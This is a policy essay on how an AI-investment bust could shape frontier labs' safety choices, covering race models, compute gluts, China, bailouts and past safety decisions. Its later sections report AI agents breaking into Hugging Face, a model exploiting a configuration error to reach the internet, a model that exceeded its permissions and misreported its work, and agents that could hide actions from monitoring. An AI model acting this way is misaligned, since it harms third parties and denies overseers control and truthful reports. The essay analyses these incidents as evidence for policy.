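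The better argument for this outcome is that a giant has more to lose and so accepts more delay, as in Gan's model. If OpenAI's researchers worked for Microsoft, a disaster would also threaten Microsoft's software and cloud businesses, and their managers would not have to worry about the next funding round. But the parent's caution might not reach the researchers in time. General Motors, Cruise's parent, stepped in late there.

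### If chips become cheap

In the other scenario, the bust leaves data centres half empty, the price of compute falls, and new entrants or developers of open models catch up. The telecoms crash is again the usual precedent. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond to argue that the networks survived after many of the companies that built them failed, and that demand eventually grew to match their capacity.

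A fibre-optic cable can still carry traffic after a decade unused, but faster and more efficient chips will have replaced an AI chip well before then. If demand for AI took as long to recover as demand for telecoms did, much of the chip surplus would be obsolete. Cheap chips would therefore help an entrant most in the first two or three years of a bust, when raising money to rent them would also be hardest.

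The size of the surplus would depend partly on how long data centres already on order keep adding compute. Suppose spending doubles in 2026 and halves in 2027, and each year's spending produces working chips a year later. Developers would then gain twice as much new compute in 2027 as in 2026, despite the drop in spending, and the amount they gain each year would not fall until 2028.

The length of the delay is uncertain. Todd suggested a couple of years only as a possibility, in a reply to a reader, and gave no data. SpaceX nearly tripled its computing capacity in a year, from 0.6 to 1.7 gigawatts, so the delay can be much shorter for a builder in a hurry. Microsoft's postponed contracts show that ordered capacity can also arrive late even when money is plentiful. In a bust, some ordered capacity might never arrive, because a half-built data centre needs more money before it can run anything,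 and a lender might choose to stop funding it.

There was no sign of a glut in late 2026. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) found that analysts were trimming their forecasts of the build-out, while companies that rent out chips reported having customers lined up for years ahead. None of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed in the summer, all at large American companies, planned to cut their AI budgets. This is good evidence that demand was strong before the slide, but weaker evidence about demand in a bust, when the customers themselves might be short of money.

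Existing developers might also use up much of the surplus. If Anthropic's customers left, it would still have to pay for most of the computing it had ordered. It could try to sublet the chips, but in a glut it would get little for them, so it might as well use them to train the next model. Such long contracts weaken the argument that a bust would slow training quickly. They could even shift compute from serving customers to research, which in Gan's model makes the race faster and more dangerous.

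Some newcomers would still benefit. Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops open models, already rents computing from SpaceX and could rent more if the price fell. Newcomers could also hire researchers laid off by failed companies. But several of the strongest developers of open models are Chinese, and American export rules limit their access to the chips that would become cheap.

The two scenarios could happen in turn. Giants could absorb weak developers in the first year, narrowing the race to four or five developers. Data centres ordered during the boom could then open with too few tenants, and newcomers would widen the race again. They would be short of both money and experience in testing dangerous models.

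### A bust in America and the race with China

Chatham House argues that a bust would help China in the long run, mainly through prices. It expects American developers to respond by laying off staff, charging more and turning to premium customers and government contracts. Chinese companies could draw on state investment, subsidies and private capital, so they could sell cheaper open models to customers the Americans had priced out, especially in developing countries. Those who built their systems on Chinese models would find it costly to switch back.

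The Chatham House article, published in December 2025, treated the lack of a clear route to profit as one of the industry's core problems. That no longer fits Anthropic, whose revenue has since grown about fourteenfold in a year and almost covers its operating costs. It still fits OpenAI, but OpenAI has recently been cutting prices to win business customers, the opposite of what Chatham House expected from a company under financial pressure.

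Selling the most AI is also different from building the most capable AI. To build it, Chinese developers need compute, and their main constraint is access to chips. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving money they had set aside for Nvidia products in 2027 to domestic alternatives, according to a Reuters story in am730's *騰訊阿里等科企據報調整採購英偉達晶片預算 轉買國產晶片* (2026). New American rules had tightened limits on their use of Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Industry executives and analysts told Reuters that relying on domestic chips might slow the companies' work on models.

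A glut in American data centres would do little for Chinese developers while the rules stood. If a bust narrowed the gap between the two countries, it would probably do so by slowing American developers. Chatham House acknowledges that a worldwide downturn could hurt Chinese developers too. State support for the industry doesn't guarantee that any one of them could keep paying for frontier training.

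The political reaction might matter more than the gap itself. Chatham House suggests that Washington might respond to a bust with tighter export controls, and warns that smugglers would get around them and China would work harder on its own chips. Washington tightened the rules in 2026 even without a bust. If American developers were running out of money, the government would have another reason to fear that China was catching up, whether or not it was, and might pay the developers to go faster.

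### Rescue by the state

President Trump told TIME magazine that he "might" take government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The government has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, investing $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the shares. That amount would cover OpenAI's operating losses for less than eleven weeks. OpenAI has also reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about 17 months of losses. But OpenAI offered it as part of a plan for Americans to share in AI's gains, so the government might not pay for it.

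Governments can also help companies without giving them cash. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, use the term "covert bailout" for looser rules, tax relief and protection from competition that prop up struggling companies. Their examples include a bill to speed up data-centre construction and financial regulators' decision to exempt some data-centre debt from key requirements. They oppose all of these measures, but a quicker permit is not necessarily a bailout just because it helps a struggling company.

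One of their examples bears directly on safety. On 12 November, as share prices fell, the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. A cash rescue at least gives a company something to lose, but if limited liability protected a developer whose model broke into someone's computers, the developer would have less financial reason to be careful just as money was getting tight.

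Opposition to a rescue comes from both left and right. Progressive Democrats in the House drafted a resolution in October against giving extra money or exceptional regulatory help to companies brought down by an AI crash, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Matthew Sherer's report for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also urges policymakers to prepare to refuse a rescue. Horowitz, a conservative commentator, argues that competition with China can't justify paying for every company that borrowed too much. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, which makes a large rescue through legislation less likely, though the president would still control the agencies.

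If lenders expect a government rescue, that can affect behaviour even if the rescue never comes. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from The People United, says that OpenAI's finance chief once called for a federal "backstop" for data-centre debt, although the company then denied wanting a guarantee. Lenders who thought the government would repay them would have less reason to check how a developer was run, just as insured depositors have less reason to check how their bank is run.

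National rivalry could then replace commercial pressure without easing the race. A rescued developer would no longer have to launch a model to survive, which would remove the pessimists' main worry, but the government would be paying it to stay ahead of China. In September, Trump rejected calls to slow development, saying "Whoever wins AI wins". Chatham House expects struggling developers to seek more military work, and thinks the US and Chinese governments would continue to put the AI race first.

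The switch might not be so complete. Washington and Beijing were already competing when private money was plentiful, so a bust would reduce the commercial pressure on developers without creating the national rivalry. Defence contracts would have to grow enormously to support a developer that loses more than $10 billion a quarter. A government also has more to lose from a catastrophe than shareholders do, because it answers for harm to the public, and it could make thorough testing a condition of its money. However, public money may not bring much control, since the US government's stake in Intel came without a seat on the board.

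## How AI developers have acted as money and rivals changed

Frontier developers have not yet faced a bust, but since 2022 they and other technology companies have made safety decisions both when money was scarce and when it was plentiful. Funding and competition did not vary at random across these companies, so their effects on the decisions are hard to isolate. The recorded reasons for the decisions also come mostly from executives defending them or employees who opposed them.

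### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

Bove (2023) reported in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* that technology companies had laid off more than 300,000 people since the start of 2022. Several companies also cut or broke up their responsible-AI teams, which looked for bias, misinformation and other harms in AI products. Few of these teams worked on catastrophic risks, so the cuts are better evidence of which staff managers let go than of how much danger managers will accept.

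Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that the company cut the team to about seven in October 2022, moving most of the others to different jobs, and laid off the remaining members in March 2023 during a round of 10,000 job cuts. After the first cut, John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice-president, told the team in recorded remarks that the company's leaders wanted OpenAI's models in customers' hands "at a very high speed".

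The prospect of a larger gain explains that first reduction better than a shortage of money does. By March 2023, Microsoft had put $11 billion into OpenAI and had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year. Nor was Microsoft reacting to a rival's chatbot, since Montgomery's meeting took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

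The team had also written a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI model to make pictures. The memo proposed blocking prompts that named living artists, whose styles the tool could copy. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking those prompts. Microsoft said it had made other changes to address the memo.

Cuts at other companies allow a rough comparison between responsible-AI teams and other staff. A Washington Post story republished by Prasashan gives figures for Twitter and Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service. Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023) covers other safety staff at Twitch, and the Australian eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* covers those at Twitter.

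| Company | Cuts across the company | Responsible-AI team | Other safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | About 75% | 17 of 18 people | 30% of trust and safety staff, and 80% of the engineers working on it |
| Twitch | 16% | Everyone, a handful of people | About 15% of those monitoring abuse |
| Microsoft | 10,000 jobs | Everyone left, fewer than 10 people | Other responsible-AI teams grew, by its own account |

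The small specialist teams lost a larger share of their staff than their companies as a whole, but the larger groups that dealt with daily abuse lost a similar or smaller share. If Twitter had laid off three-quarters of its staff at random, a team of 18 would have lost at least 17 people only about 4% of the time. However, companies often close whole teams, which makes such extremes more common. Journalists were also more likely to write about a team that vanished than one that survived. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* put the number of ethics staff laid off in the dozens, among tens of thousands of layoffs, and Google said it couldn't give a proportion.

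Besides responsible-AI staff, companies were cutting recruiters and diversity staff especially hard, McGlauflin and Confino (2022) found in *Tech Layoffs Are Disproportionately Hitting HR and Corporate Diversity Teams*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted a higher proportion of engineers, according to Duffy (2023), in *‘It’s an especially bad time’*. Talley and Zhang (2023), in *Data Scientists at Meta Mostly Unaffected in 2022 Q4 layoffs*, found only 16 data scientists among the 2,746 people in public records of Meta's California layoffs, though that count is hard to interpret without knowing how many data scientists Meta employed. Managers seem to have protected the people who built products, and responsible-AI teams mostly advised those people. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's team, told The Washington Post that companies saw AI ethics as "a cost center, not a revenue center".

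Closing a team doesn't always end its work. When Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022, it expected to give most of them other jobs, Fortune (2022) reported. In November 2023, it moved most of another team, Responsible AI, into its generative AI group, which Verdict described as part of a plan to put more resources into that technology. Staff who work alongside engineers may notice problems earlier, but they also report to a manager who wants to ship products.

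When Twitter cut staff, its typical response to a report of an abusive tweet became 20% slower, and its response to a report about a direct message became 75% slower. The staff cuts may not be the whole cause, because the new owner, Elon Musk, changed much else at the same time, including letting thousands of banned accounts return. Members of the responsible-AI team had also expected Musk to close the team once he took over, whatever the state of the economy.

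OpenAI was expanding during the same downturn. It told The Washington Post that it was hiring for policy research, trust and safety, and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend). A developer with generous backers could add safety staff while the rest of the industry shrank, which gives some support to the pessimistic view of a bust.

### Decisions attributed to rivals

Later decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies can loosen safety rules even when they have plenty of money. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* added that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models. It linked the change to competition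 from Google, Meta and xAI. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion at the time.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the company's testing. He said automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder. A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing unfinished versions of its models, and OpenAI replied that these were nearly identical to the final ones. Automation makes the number of days a poor measure of how much testing took place. But one person who was still testing the models called the shorter schedule reckless, and testers are well placed to know what they didn't have time to test.

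Also in April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that before doing so it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In Polborn's model, every player matches its most reckless rival, and this clause would let OpenAI move part of the way toward doing the same. A bust would make that less likely only if the reckless rival was among the companies that failed.

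The companies' motives are hard to judge from outside. A critic of OpenAI's revised framework told Fortune (2025) that the company might have downgraded the danger of deception just to chase revenue. Another researcher thought it reasonable to handle that danger through the terms of service, because testers struggle to measure it before release.

In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, describes OpenAI moving resources from planned products to compete with Google. This is good evidence that a rival's progress can quickly change a developer's priorities. It is much weaker evidence of cutting corners on safety, because in Qi's account the resources came from other products, not from safety work.

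Two months later, Anthropic dropped its strictest promise, which was to pause training or delay a release whenever its safety measures lagged behind its models' abilities. It did so because of its rivals, at a time when its revenue was growing fast and it had no shortage of money. Qi quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if other developers carried on. In the main scenario of Gan's model, however, one developer's slowdown leads its rivals to slow down too, which suggests that stopping alone would help. Kaplan would be closer to the truth if Anthropic's rivals sped up to fill the gap, or if a careful developer could do more good by staying at the front.

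OpenAI was responding to Google, Meta and xAI, which are more likely than OpenAI to survive a bust. That weakens the hopeful view that a bust would relieve this kind of pressure by removing rivals.

### Pauses while money was plentiful

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

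OpenAI reacted by stopping its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, and allowed each kind of work to resume only after a review. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had moved resources towards safety.

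OpenAI named two triggers: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level OpenAI's framework defines as Critical. It did not list money or rivals as triggers. It wrote that the new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also expanded its automatic monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the compute cost of the work being monitored.

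The delay was fairly short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, Gangwar (2026) wrote that OpenAI released two more models later that month, and called the pace breakneck.

A second incident soon led to another pause. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found and resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. The pause therefore lasted at most 11 days.

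In the same period, OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but announced on 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions or report accurately on its work. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reported that OpenAI may still train later models from the same base, so it may not have wasted all the money it spent on GPT-6.1.

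Two rivals also paused or delayed work. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In August, it wrote that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It later postponed part of its next flagship model's training by at least six weeks. Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat.

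### Money or incidents?

The companies may have been able to afford these pauses because money was plentiful, or the incidents may have forced them to pause regardless of their finances. Comparing these pauses with the earlier decisions helps to tell the two explanations apart.

| Decision | Money | Rivals | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft closes its ethics team, 2022–23 | Cutting jobs while investing billions in OpenAI | A chance to take search business from Google | It was moving the work into product teams |
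| OpenAI shortens testing, by April 2025 | Worth $300 billion to investors | Close competition with Google, Meta and xAI | Automated tests are more efficient |
| OpenAI declares "code red", December 2025 | Heavy losses, but willing investors | Google had overtaken ChatGPT on important tests | It needed to respond to Google |
| Anthropic drops its pledge, February 2026 | Fast-growing revenue | Other developers were still advancing | Pausing alone would not help |
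| OpenAI pauses training, summer 2026 | Willing investors | Rivals kept releasing models | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Astra might be a dangerous hacker |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Seeking investment at a valuation of $1.4 trillion | Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier | The model exceeded its permissions |

OpenAI and Anthropic had plenty of money both when they loosened their rules and when they paused, so money alone can't explain the pauses. Their rivals didn't leave the race in between, either. The clearest change was that the companies' own models had broken into other organisations' computers. Uber similarly added safeguards after its fatal crash.

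Scrutiny of AI developers increased at the same time. Two days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun weeks earlier. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position has reasons to hold back a model that exceeds its permissions, even if its managers care only about lawsuits and regulation.

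Money still matters, because a two-week pause uses up very little of a three-year runway like OpenAI's but a much larger share of a runway of only a few months. The pauses were all at companies that could afford them, so nobody has yet seen how a developer short of money responds to a similar incident.

Maksimovic and Titman's theory of reputation suggests that a developer short of money would be more likely to keep some kinds of restraint than others. To protect sales, it might still hold back a model that misreported its work. But it could save a lot of compute by no longer monitoring its internal research, and customers wouldn't notice.

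The cost of OpenAI's caution is hard to estimate. Its revenue stalled that autumn, and shelving GPT-6.1 may have contributed, but so may Anthropic's launch of better models or the fall in share prices. If investors come to blame the delay for this, OpenAI's managers may be less willing to shelve the next model.

Anthropic's six-week postponement is a slightly harder test of restraint, since the news came after AI share prices had begun to fall. But Anthropic also had plenty of cash from its share sale. Its decision suggests that a falling market alone doesn't end restraint, though a bust would put developers under much more pressure.

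### Promises to slow down together

Developers have also discussed a joint slowdown. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the call to slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" also called for a joint slowdown.

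Zuckerberg was less keen to slow down, and implied that the industry as a whole had no need to. Meta's advertising profits make it one of the developers best able to afford a pause, so a secure income does not guarantee that a developer will support one.

On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, they agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. None of these measures would by itself slow a company's training, so the accord falls far short of the common rule that removes most of the danger in Gan's model.

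A struggling developer could probably afford an auditor and a few resident evaluators, whose fees are tiny compared with the cost of compute. Keeping a promise to delay a model would cost much more. Qi's analysis of two companies choosing when to release gives some idea of how the temptation to break such a promise might grow. Each company's AI model improves and becomes safer with time, but the first to release takes more of the market.

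Suppose that a model gets 63% of the way to its best possible quality in a year and that the first company to release takes 60% of the market. These release times follow from Qi's formulas:

| Discount rate | Two rivals | One company with no rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 8.6 months | 29 months |
| 30% a year | 5.8 months | 18 months |

In the model, if a bust tripled the discount rate and both rivals survived, they would release their AI systems about a third sooner and in a less finished state. If one rival failed, the survivor would wait much longer than either did before the bust, even though its capital would be more expensive. The second result supports the hope that a bust would ease the race, but only because the survivor in the model has no rivals left, whereas a real bust would probably leave several. The model also leaves out the possibility that a company runs out of cash.

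Qi finds that a fixed waiting period can backfire if developers must stop improving a model once they announce it. They then announce earlier to keep their place in the queue, and release a worse model on the same date. A required quality standard avoids this because a developer gains nothing by announcing a model that can't meet it. A joint promise to pass certain tests would therefore be safer than a promise to wait six weeks.

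Qi also finds that voluntary promises can hold if they are public and rivals can detect a breach. Detecting a breach may be difficult even when outsiders have access to the company. One former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that they could never really tell what the company had promised on safety or whether it had kept its word. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that agents at OpenAI could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this, so a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise would have had to rely on OpenAI's statement.
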